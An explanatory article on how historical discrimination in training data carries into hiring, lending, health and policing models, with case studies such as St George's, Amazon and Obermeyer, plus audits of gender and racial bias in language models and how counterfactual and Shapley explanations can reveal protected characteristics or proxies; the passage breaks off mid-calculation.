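# Bias inherited from historical training data, and what happens when explanations expose protected characteristics

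## Training data, protected characteristics and explanations

Employers, lenders, courts and hospitals use machine-learning models to help decide whom to interview, whose loan to approve, whom to release before trial and who should get extra care. These models learn from records of earlier cases. If the earlier decisions were discriminatory, or the people in the records lived under unequal conditions, the records reflect that, and a model that fits them closely will tend to repeat it. An explanation of a decision may then show that the result was affected by race, sex or another characteristic covered by discrimination law, or by something closely tied to one.

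In the 1980s, a British medical school developed a computer program to help sort its applicants, who far outnumbered its places. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, reports that the program was based on admission files from earlier years, when staff had made the selection themselves. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the staff had done so.

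### How a model learns from past cases

A bank that wants to predict whether applicants will repay a loan can start with its records of past loans. Each record contains inputs, such as the borrower's income, debts, years in the current job and postcode. It also contains a label, which is the outcome the model is to predict, in this case "repaid" or "defaulted". A training algorithm then searches for a formula that turns the inputs into a number, called the score, that is as close as possible to the labels across all the past loans.

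*Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, writes the ideal score as r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of people with inputs x whose label was positive. If 80 of every 100 past borrowers with a certain income, debt and job history repaid, a new applicant with the same inputs scores 0.80. No bank has enough past borrowers to cover every combination of inputs, so the algorithm approximates the score, in effect using similar cases.

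The bank turns scores into decisions by setting a cutoff and approving everyone above it. The right cutoff depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and a default loses it 4. Lending to someone with score p is then profitable on average if p × 1 is greater than (1 − p) × 4, that is, if p is above 0.80. If the gain and loss were equal, the cutoff would be 0.50.

The algorithm has no access to the truth apart from the labels, which *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes as the "ground truth" that models learn to replicate. This may do little harm for loans, since repayment is fairly easy to observe. It is harder to choose a label for good employees. If a company uses performance reviews, the data inherit any biases of the managers who wrote them, as the textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, points out.

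### Historical bias

Historical bias is bias in training data that arises because the recorded decisions or conditions were discriminatory or unequal. Its two forms call for different remedies.

In one case, the record is false because a qualified person was marked down, so the label misstates what that person could do. Suresh and Guttag (2019) illustrate this in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* with two imaginary engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses more smiles on women than on men, and she reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague trains a model on people's ratings of job candidates, and it rarely predicts that a woman will be suitable. He also collects many more rated women, but the model doesn't improve. More data helped the smile detector because it had too few pictures of women, whereas the hiring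 ratings were themselves biased against women, and more ratings from the same source have the same bias.

This bias is hard to notice. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have applied for a job over the years, and 50 in each group could do it well. Managers rated all 50 capable men as suitable but only 35 of the capable women. A model that reproduces these ratings perfectly will pass 35 women and reject 15 who were qualified. If the company checks the model against further ratings by the same managers, it will find no errors.

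Historical data can misrepresent a group even when nobody involved was prejudiced. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) describe lenders who count only loans repaid through formal banks. Immigrant communities have, at least historically, done more of their lending informally, so this count understates how reliably their members repay.

In the other form of historical bias, the record accurately describes an unequal world. Suppose every label in the bank's files is correct, and 90 of 100 borrowers in one group repaid, compared with 80 of 100 in another, because members of the second group earned less and had fewer savings to fall back on when they lost a job. The objection to a model that accurately reproduces this gap is that the conditions behind it are unequal and the lender would add to them. Suresh and Guttag give the example of image search.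 Women made up 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and whether a search for "CEO" should return pictures in that proportion is an open question that better measurement cannot answer.

Correcting false labels makes the model more accurate and fairer to the people it had rated too low. But if the record is accurate and the model already predicts as well as its inputs allow, narrowing the gap makes the predictions less accurate, and somebody has to decide whether that is worth the lost accuracy.

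Many datasets contain both false labels and accurate records of unequal conditions. Whether a label is false depends on what it is supposed to measure. Police records are accurate about whom the police arrested, but they are a poor guide to who committed crimes if officers watched some neighbourhoods more closely than others. Mitchell and colleagues argue that even a perfect measure of crime, which would be free of statistical bias, would still reflect society's inequalities, including choices about what to define as a crime. An analyst usually cannot tell the two forms of bias apart from the data alone. Women might have a lower rate of good ratings because managers were unfair or because women had been denied training, and the data would look the same in either case. The analyst also needs to know how the records came about.

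Terms and definitions vary across the literature. Suresh and Guttag use "historical bias" only for bias in an accurate record and "measurement bias" for bias in a false one, while Mitchell and colleagues use the terms "societal" and "statistical" bias. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a relevant variable depending on a person's group when "in principle it should not", which makes a moral judgment part of the definition.

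### Protected characteristics and proxies

A protected characteristic is a trait that the law restricts as a basis for decisions. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine: race, sex, age, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. In the United States, each statute has its own list, according to *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, another chapter of the same textbook. For example, the credit law covers marital status and receipt of public assistance, but the main employment law does not.

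Many decisions that people would call unfair are based on characteristics outside these lists. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, give the example of a lender that rejects an applicant for owning an Android phone instead of an iPhone. The phone may well be a better indicator of income than of default risk, but income and spending habits are not protected characteristics in UK law, so the refusal would not in itself be unlawful.

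A proxy is a permitted input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about a protected characteristic. Postcode is the usual example, because in a city where ethnic groups live apart, an address provides a good deal of information about ethnicity. Many weak signals can also combine to form a proxy. *Classification* notes that visits to Pinterest once had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such visit reveals almost nothing, but a browsing history with many similar correlations can identify a person's sex fairly well.

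An input can carry information about a protected characteristic without the model using it. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, treats proxy use as causal, meaning that the input has to affect the prediction. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, build on the same distinction between a proxy's capacity and its use. For example, a bank may hold every applicant's postcode but have a model that doesn't use it. Someone has to examine the model's behaviour to find out whether it does, and explanations can help with this.

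### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination is the British and European term for treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. US law calls it disparate treatment. A guide by the Stanford AI Lab borrows an example from US enforcement guidance, in which a company has a rule of dismissing any worker charged with stealing its property. If it dismisses a Black worker under this rule but only suspends white workers charged with the same thing, race is the likely reason unless the company can show another. Disparate treatment requires intentional discrimination, although a court can infer the intention from the difference in treatment, whereas in the UK, as Sargeant and Magnusson explain, motive is irrelevant and it is enough that the characteristic was the reason. The prohibition can apply even when the characteristic does predict the outcome. For example, insurers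 in the European Union may no longer charge men and women different premiums, even if accurate statistics support the difference.

Indirect discrimination, called disparate impact in the United States, occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Suppose a company prefers applicants who are likely to be punctual. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that people with an immigrant background may on average be poorer, live further from work and lose more time to traffic and late trains, so the rule counts against them even if they do the job better in other respects. This can happen without anyone intending it. Under the Equality Act, the company would have to show that its rule is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". In a US court, the worker first shows a gap in selection rates, and the employer then offers a business justification.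 The worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, which is another rule or model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap.

The National Consumer Law Center reports in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that a 2026 U.S. federal rule removed disparate impact from the main credit regulation, following an executive order of April 2025. Disparate impact remains in the Civil Rights Act for employment, as Burrows (2026) stresses in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*.

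### Four kinds of explanation

Some laws also give people a right to know the reasons for decisions about them. A US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the main reasons, and European Union law provides for explanations of certain automated decisions. What counts as an explanation varies considerably, and four kinds matter most here.

A feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs. Say the bank's average score is 0.85 and one applicant gets 0.70, below the cutoff of 0.80. An attribution might assign −0.12 to her debts, −0.06 to her short time in the job, −0.02 to her postcode and +0.05 to her income, which add up to the −0.15 difference from the average. The best-known method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

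A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's debts had been £3,000 lower. This gives the applicant something to act on. Counterfactuals can also be used to test for discrimination. If an auditor changes only the applicant's sex and the model then approves a loan it had refused, its decision depends on sex.

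The list of reasons sent to a refused applicant is much shorter, often no more than four items such as "too much existing debt" or "too little time in present job". A lender can produce it by ranking the inputs according to how much they lowered the score and listing the top few. In the example above, a letter with only two reasons would mention the debts and the job but omit the postcode, which also counted against her.

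Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text that a language model gives as its reasons before or with an answer. An employer might ask a model to compare two CVs and get back a choice along with a paragraph on experience and qualifications. The model generates that paragraph too, and it may not mention everything that affected the choice, even if it reads like a person's account of a decision. For instance, an applicant's name could have decided the outcome without appearing in the text.

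### Where the duties collide

An organisation may have a duty not to use a protected characteristic, not to produce unjustified gaps between groups, and to give true reasons for its decisions. These duties can conflict when the training data contains records of discrimination, though they seldom would with clean data from an equal society.

If the company whose managers marked women down includes sex among its model's inputs, the model can learn to subtract points for being a woman. That is direct discrimination, and a feature attribution may well reveal it. If the company removes sex, the model may still apply part of the penalty through proxies such as career breaks or part-time work. Fewer women would then pass, and the company would have to justify a gap that began with its own managers. It could add points for women or lower their cutoff, but it would then be using sex again, to the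 disadvantage of some men.

The duty to give reasons makes each of these choices visible. A woman who learns that she was refused an interview because of a career break has part of the basis for a claim of indirect discrimination. A vaguer letter would spare the company that risk but would not tell her the truth. If the records were accurate, and applicants with career breaks did leave sooner or borrowers from a poor district did default more often, the organisation can answer that its reason was true and relevant. The dispute is then about whether a relevant reason is good enough when past discrimination helped to make it relevant.

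## How past discrimination gets into a trained model

Historical bias can enter a model through labels that record biased decisions or measure the wrong thing. It can also enter because nobody knows how the people an organisation turned away would have done, because a model's predictions determine which data are collected next, or because the text used to train a language model is biased.

### Labels that are past decisions

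St George's medical school in London used an admissions program that copied its staff's decisions. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* recounts how Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and an admissions assessor, began writing the program in the 1970s to save time on the first round of selection. In that round, assessors rejected about three-quarters of applicants on their written forms alone. Franglen studied how he and his colleagues made these choices and wrote rules to mimic them, which he hoped would also make the process more consistent. In 1979 the program and the assessors both graded that year's applicants, and they agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

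The application form did not ask about race, so the program classed people as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian" from their surname and place of birth. Applicants could lose 15 points for a non-European name, and women lost 3 points on average. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reports that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed out on an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The editorial stresses that the program added no bias, since Franglen had adjusted it until it matched the selection panel.

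The discovery was partly luck. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020), then a senior lecturer at the school, recalls passing an office in late 1986 where an administrator was entering applications. Collier asked him to set one applicant to male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19. When he changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37. Higher scores were worse, and the administrator said the first version would get an interview and the second would not. The 18-point difference is the sum of the two penalties.

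Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, which published its findings in February 1988. Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988) records a minister telling Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven. The program's weights made this proof possible because they showed how many points it took off for a foreign name. Assessors at many schools may have been marking down the same people without leaving such a record.

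Admission figures alone would have suggested that St George's had no problem, since about 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge (1995) explains in *Figure it out* that many of the non-Caucasian students had got in on their grades through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their remaining places after exam results come out. Of the non-Caucasian students, 37% had entered this way, compared with 11% of Caucasian students. The commission recommended that application forms include a question about race, because otherwise nobody could compare the people a school accepted with the people who applied.

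The program's weights could be read, but this helped little until someone who objected to them examined them. According to Collier, a senior committee had reviewed the program before the school adopted it and found nothing wrong. The administrator had raised concerns in 1984, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential.

Franglen chose the inputs and set the weights by hand, but a training algorithm can arrive at similar weights without anyone deciding that sex or race should count. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that Amazon began a project in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team created 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés submitted over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 the company had realised that the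 ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

Amazon edited the models to ignore these terms, but Dastin's sources said the models could still discriminate in other ways. For example, the models already favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Deleting "women's" removes an obvious sign of an applicant's sex but leaves thousands of weaker ones. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

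The Amazon case is weaker evidence than St George's. It comes from five anonymous people, and Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, so bias was not the only reason to drop it. Dastin does not say what outcome the model was trained to predict, which matters because a model does not learn to mark women down just because there are few of them in the data. If 900 men and 100 women apply and a company hires a tenth of each, the word "women's" does not help a model predict who gets hired. The model learns to penalize the word if the company hired women at a lower rate than similar men, or if the model's score measures how closely a résumé resembles those of past employees, most of whom were men.

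Regulators have objected to labels of this kind in lending too. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* describes a $2.5 million settlement that Massachusetts reached in July 2025 with the student lender Earnest Operations. The state alleged that the company's AI was more likely to refuse Black and Hispanic borrowers or offer them worse terms. It also faulted Earnest for training its models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions".

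### A worked example, with and without the group

Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people have applied to a company, 500 from group A and 500 from group B, and managers hired 80% of A and 50% of B. A model trained on these decisions with group as an input scores every member of A at 0.80 and every member of B at 0.50, because nothing else in the data distinguishes the applicants.

The company then removes group membership from the inputs but keeps the neighbourhood. In this city, 90% of group A and 10% of group B live in the north, which gives the following records.

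| Neighbourhood | Applicants from A | Applicants from B | Hired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 450 | 50 | 360 + 25 = 385 | 0.77 |
| South | 50 | 450 | 40 + 225 = 265 | 0.53 |

The managers did not consider where anyone lived, but the model uses the neighbourhood as a proxy for the group. The average score is 0.9 × 0.77 + 0.1 × 0.53 = 0.746 for A and 0.1 × 0.77 + 0.9 × 0.53 = 0.554 for B. The gap has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.192, so 64% of it remains. An explanation of any single score would mention only the neighbourhood.

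How much of the gap survives depends on how well the remaining inputs reveal the group. In this example, the correlation between group and neighbourhood is 0.8, and the surviving share is its square, 0.64. If 70% of A and 30% of B lived in the north, the correlation would be 0.4 and only 16% of the gap would survive. If 99% of A and 1% of B lived there, 96% of the gap would survive. A model that combines many weak proxies may come close to this last case.

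With a cutoff of 0.6, everyone in the north passes and everyone in the south fails, so 90% of A and 10% of B get through. The gap between the groups is 80 percentage points, compared with 30 under the managers. The managers had hired half of B, including many people from the south, but the model gives all southerners the same score, so the cutoff rejects all of them. The 50 members of A who live in the south also fail, because of how the managers treated their neighbours.

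The gap depends on the cutoff. At 0.5 everybody passes and the gap disappears, though few employers can hire everyone. If the company wants 650 people, the number its managers hired, it can take all 500 from the north and pick 150 at random from the south. It then hires 93% of A and 37% of B, a gap of 56 points. Real applicants differ in their qualifications, which spreads out the scores and would usually reduce this effect. But a model can fit its labels well, have no data on group membership and still produce a wider gap than the managers whose decisions it learned from.

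### Labels that measure the wrong thing

The labels in the hiring example were unfair decisions. A label can also accurately record something other than what the organisation cares about. The best-documented case comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places on these programmes are expensive, so many health systems use an algorithm to find the patients who need them most.

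Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied a widely used algorithm with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but excluded race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

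The algorithm treated Black and White patients much the same when judged by cost, the label it was trained to predict. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia at a given score.

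Differences in spending explain the discrepancy. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients, so an algorithm that predicts spending accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that poorer patients have more trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, and that Black patients may trust doctors less or receive different treatment from them. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor and found that those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

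To measure the effect on admissions to the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better algorithm could not achieve the full increase, because the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year in question, which would not be available in advance.

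Obermeyer and colleagues' second experiment is closer to what a developer could do. They trained new models on the hospital's data, all without race, and changed only the label. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at predicting spending. Patients in its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's group. They call this the largest difference in performance between the models.

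Spending is still a tempting label. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that it summarises a patient's needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning. Obermeyer's team then worked on the problem with the algorithm's developer, which was willing to reconsider.

Doctors had the final say over many enrolments, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. If the hospital had enrolled people at random among those with similar scores, their share would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

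### Outcomes that nobody observes

A bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them, which limits repayment as a label even though it looks better than a loan officer's opinion. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) observes that, similarly, an employer sees the job performance only of people it hired, and a court learns about reoffending only from prisoners it released.

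Suppose loan officers used to refuse everyone who had lived in the country for less than three years, and most of these applicants belonged to one ethnic minority. If 88 of every 100 would have repaid, lending to them would have been profitable at the cutoff of 0.80 used earlier. But the bank never lent to them, so it has no repayment labels for them. A model trained on its other customers will still score new arrivals, based on customers who resemble them in other ways, and the bank has no data to check those scores. If the score is 0.75, the bank refuses them again, and next year's records will also lack repayment data for them.

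The bank could fill in the missing repayment data by counting its past refusals as defaults, but then the labels would again reflect the officers' prejudice. It would learn more by lending to some applicants it would normally refuse, although it would bear the losses if they defaulted.

Missing outcomes can also make a group look like a better credit risk than it is. If officers lent only to exceptionally safe minority applicants, the minority borrowers on file will have excellent repayment records. A model that lacks the information the officers relied on may then rate other members of the group too highly. The direction of the error depends on how the officers chose borrowers, which the repayment data do not show.

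A bank also notices only one of the two kinds of mistake. When it lends to someone who defaults, it loses money and gains a record that can correct the model. When it refuses someone who would have repaid, it loses a little profit without noticing. Its data therefore correct overestimates of a group's repayment rate more readily than underestimates.

### Predictions that decide what data come next

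Missing outcomes become a larger problem when an organisation keeps retraining its model on the results of its own decisions. Predictive policing is the standard example. Software uses records of past crimes to forecast where crime will occur, police patrol those areas, and the crimes they discover go into the data for the next forecast. Officers make no such discoveries in areas they don't patrol.

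Ensign and colleagues model this with one officer and two areas. An urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B, in proportion to the crimes on record. Each day the officer draws a ball, goes to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the officer should end up dividing the time equally, but Ensign and colleagues show that this generally doesn't happen. The long-run share of patrols in A follows a probability distribution that depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. If past policing left three times as many recorded crimes in A as in B, A will on average get three-quarters of the patrols indefinitely, because the officer never collects the evidence that would correct the imbalance.

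When the crime rates differ, all patrols eventually go to the area with more crime, even if the difference is small. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. With equal patrols, A produces 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.11) = 47.6% of new discoveries, which is also its true share of crime. As these discoveries are recorded, patrols shift towards B. Once A gets 47.6% of the patrols, it produces only 45.2% of discoveries, because the officer is there less often. A's share of patrols then keeps falling towards zero.

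The runaway effect can develop very slowly. A rough calculation from the same model shows that B's crime records would have to grow about 31 billion-fold before A's share of patrols fell from a half to a tenth. If B's rate were 20% instead of 11%, an 81-fold increase would be enough. The runaway effect is therefore a practical concern when the areas' rates differ substantially, but when they are similar, the greater danger is that the initial imbalance persists.

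Police also learn about crimes from residents' reports, which do not depend on where officers patrol and so weaken the loop without removing it. In the 10% and 11% example, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives A a long-run share of 46.4% if reports have half the weight in the data, close to the correct 47.6%. If reports have only a tenth of the weight, A gets 37.6%. These figures assume that residents of both areas report crime equally reliably. Drug offences are a harder case if few people report them, because the data then consist largely of what officers found.

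Ensign and colleagues build on a 2016 simulation by Lum and Isaac, who applied the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial policing system, to drug crime records from Oakland, California. Lum and Isaac compared the forecasts with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health data. The algorithm repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions diverged from the estimated pattern of drug use. PredPol's method may move faster than the urn because it gives recent crimes more weight and sends officers to the areas with the highest forecasts instead of choosing at random. Both results come from models of policing, not from measurements in a city that used the software.

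Ensign and colleagues also show that a police force can stop the runaway loop by changing the crime data it feeds into the software, without altering the software itself. The company in the hiring example would face a similar choice if it retrained its model each year. With a cutoff of 0.6, it would hire only from the north and get no new evidence about applicants from the south unless it deliberately hired some.

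### Text used to train language models

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, so the next word serves as its label. Most of this text has nothing to do with selecting job applicants, but it includes what people have written about men, women and ethnic groups. Researchers first measured the effect of such text in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts are close together. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites two such studies from 2016 and 2017. One found that embeddings completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", and the other found that male names were closer to words about careers and female names to words about family. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights cites a similar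 finding for race, in which names common among European Americans were closer to words such as "honest" and names common among African Americans to words such as "sickness".

Developers then train the model further, often on people's ratings of its answers. This can weaken or reverse what the model absorbed from the text, so tests of the finished model measure the combined effect of both stages. The usual test is a résumé audit, a method social scientists developed to study employers. Researchers send out identical applications under different names and compare the responses. In a 2004 American experiment, applicants with White-sounding names got 50% more calls for interviews than those with Black-sounding names. A later experiment with more than 83,000 applications found a smaller difference of 2.1 percentage points.

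Several audits have found that language models favour women in hiring, although models that simply reproduced the past would be expected to favour men. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in Japan, where women hold only about 11% of managerial positions. The researchers converted 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and submitted each one under 12 male and 12 female first names, with the same surname throughout. The models scored the female versions 0.162 points higher on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.121 to 0.203), and the preference was statistically significant in four of the five models. It almost vanished when the researchers removed the name, which confirms that the name caused it. A difference of this size would matter mainly to applicants close to a cutoff.

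Hoffstedde and colleagues mention two larger studies with similar results. One found that seven of ten models showed significant bias against men in at least one industry, and the other found that nearly all of 22 models preferred women across 70 professions. One suggested explanation is that developers overcorrected when they trained the models not to discriminate against women. These audits do not test that explanation because they compare finished models rather than the same model before and after that training.

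Models that prefer women in hiring may not extend that preference to pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave 120 résumés to seven older models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, and asked in separate queries whether to hire the candidate, how qualified the candidate was and what salary to offer. The models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé. Most still recommended lower pay for women, though the gap was under 3 cents on the dollar across all industries.

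In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a pay gap in the same direction in a much larger test. They wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human resources expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

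Part of this gap comes from adjectives that the researchers added to reflect how people often describe men and women, such as "decisive" in male versions and "empathetic" in female ones. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues used the same adjectives for both sexes and changed only the name, title and pronouns. The male details still raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role. Where the effect was detectable, it explained roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. The stereotyped wording accounted for the rest, so an applicant could lose money because of how a referee describes her, even if her name doesn't affect the estimate.

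Models might favour women for a job and still suggest paying them less because the two tasks differ, though this explanation is speculative. Estimating a salary can lead a model to predict what people earn, and its training text describes a world in which women earn less. Recommending a candidate requires a judgment, and developers have worked harder to discourage prejudice in such judgments.

The results for race are less consistent. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment with about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. They also cite a study in which models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates once the prompt included realistic details about the employer.

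The job advertisement can also affect the result. Kitahara and Yamaguchi asked six small open models how well various jobs suited candidates who differed only in their stated sex or race. Advertisements with assertive words such as "competitive" led to lower scores for women, and cooperative language partly reversed this. In the main test, the job titles changed along with the wording, so the wording may not explain all of the difference. For race, they kept the titles the same. When an advertisement asked for a "seamless cultural fit" or a "polished professional style", non-White candidates scored much lower than White candidates.

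Models that do the same task can favour different groups. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four embedding models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job advertisement. With a model from Cohere, White women were the most common group in the top 10% of résumés 48% of the time, and Black men 4% of the time. With a model from Mistral, White men were the most common group 73% of the time, and White women 5%. An employer could therefore change which group its screening favours just by switching suppliers.

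Some of these differences may have little to do with sex or race. When Seshadri and colleagues changed the name on a résumé that had ranked in the top five, it dropped out of the top five nearly half the time. But the rankings were sometimes about as sensitive to a few typing errors, a change in line breaks or a different name from the same group. An auditor who changes only "Emily" to "Jamal" and sees the applicant's rank fall could therefore mistake an unstable ranking for discrimination. Auditors can distinguish the two by repeating the test with many names, including pairs from the same group.

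## What an explanation exposes

An explanation can reveal a protected characteristic in three ways. It can show that the model used the characteristic, list a proxy for it as a reason, or contain enough information for someone else to work out an applicant's race or sex, even if the applicant never disclosed it. An employer may face a discrimination claim if its model uses a protected characteristic or a proxy for one, whereas inferring an applicant's race or sex from an explanation is mainly a privacy problem.

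The hiring example from the previous section, where the average score is 0.65 and the cutoff 0.6, can illustrate all of these.

### Explanations that name the characteristic

Suppose the company kept group membership among the model's inputs. A qualified applicant from group B scores 0.50, and her feature attribution has a single entry, "group: −0.15". Her counterfactual explanation is "in group A you would have passed", because everyone in A scores 0.80. Both explanations are accurate, and either would be strong evidence that the company treated her worse because of her group.

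Models with more inputs give less clear results. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. Fairness researchers often use these data because models trained on them tend to be biased against Black students. For each of five students, Wachter and colleagues searched for the smallest change in the inputs that would produce a prediction of 0, which meant an average student.

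One Black student had an LSAT score of 28 and a prediction of −0.77. According to the explanation, the prediction would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 and been white. The other Black student's explanation also raised the LSAT score and changed the student's race to white. The three white students' explanations mentioned only the LSAT. One of these students had scored 18.3 and would have needed 34.9.

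The same model scored all five students, but only the Black students could have learned from their explanations that race mattered. Wachter and colleagues conclude that if a counterfactual changes someone's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race. Race may still matter when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because a counterfactual describes only one of the changes that would have led to a different result.

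The search method also affects what a counterfactual contains. The researchers coded white as 0 and Black as 1, and at first the search returned meaningless values for race, such as −0.3. They then ran it with race fixed at 0 and again at 1, and kept the result closer to the student's real data. They tried three definitions of "closer". With the simplest, the first Black student's LSAT score barely changed, but the grade average rose from 3.3 to 5.3, which is outside the range students actually get. The explanation with an LSAT score of 33.5 came from a definition that accounts for how much each input normally varies. The finding about race was more stable, since both Black students' explanations included being white under all three definitions.

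Such a finding does not prove that a decision was illegal. Wachter and colleagues note that some circumstances may justify using a protected characteristic.

### Explanations that name a proxy

Suppose the company removes group membership and keeps the neighbourhood. An applicant from B who lives in the south scores 0.53, and her attribution is "neighbourhood: −0.12". This is also accurate. She could recognise the neighbourhood as a proxy only if she knew that 450 of the 500 applicants from the south belong to B, which her explanation does not include. The 50 members of A who live in the south get the same explanation.

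If an auditor changes only her group, her score stays at 0.53. But *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner et al., 2017) defines a decision as fair towards someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. If group membership affects where people in this city can live, then as a member of A she would probably have lived in the north, as 90% of A do. Her expected score would have been 0.746, and she would probably have passed.

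This second question is closer to what people usually mean by discrimination, but answering it requires a causal model of how group membership affects everything else about a person. Wachter and colleagues avoid such models, arguing that companies would find it extremely hard to build an accurate one and explain it to the public.

### Two versions of the Shapley value

Feature attributions have a similar ambiguity, which is easiest to see by working through the calculation. The Shapley value bases each player's share on what that player adds to every possible coalition, as *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) explains. To explain a model, researchers treat the inputs as the players and the score as the payoff. They start with the average score, reveal the applicant's inputs one at a time, and record how much each one changes the expected score. The result depends on the order, so they average over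 all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the attribution for input i, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over all n! orders. S is the set of inputs revealed before i, and v(S) is the expected score when only those inputs are known.

The formula does not specify what to assume about inputs still unknown. The interventional version draws their values from the whole population, as if they were unrelated to the known inputs. The conditional version, also called observational, draws them from people with the same known inputs.

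Suppose an auditor lists the group as an input to the second model, which ignores it. In the interventional version, revealing that the applicant is in B leaves the expected score at 0.65, and revealing that she lives in the south lowers it to 0.53. The group therefore gets 0 and the neighbourhood gets −0.12.

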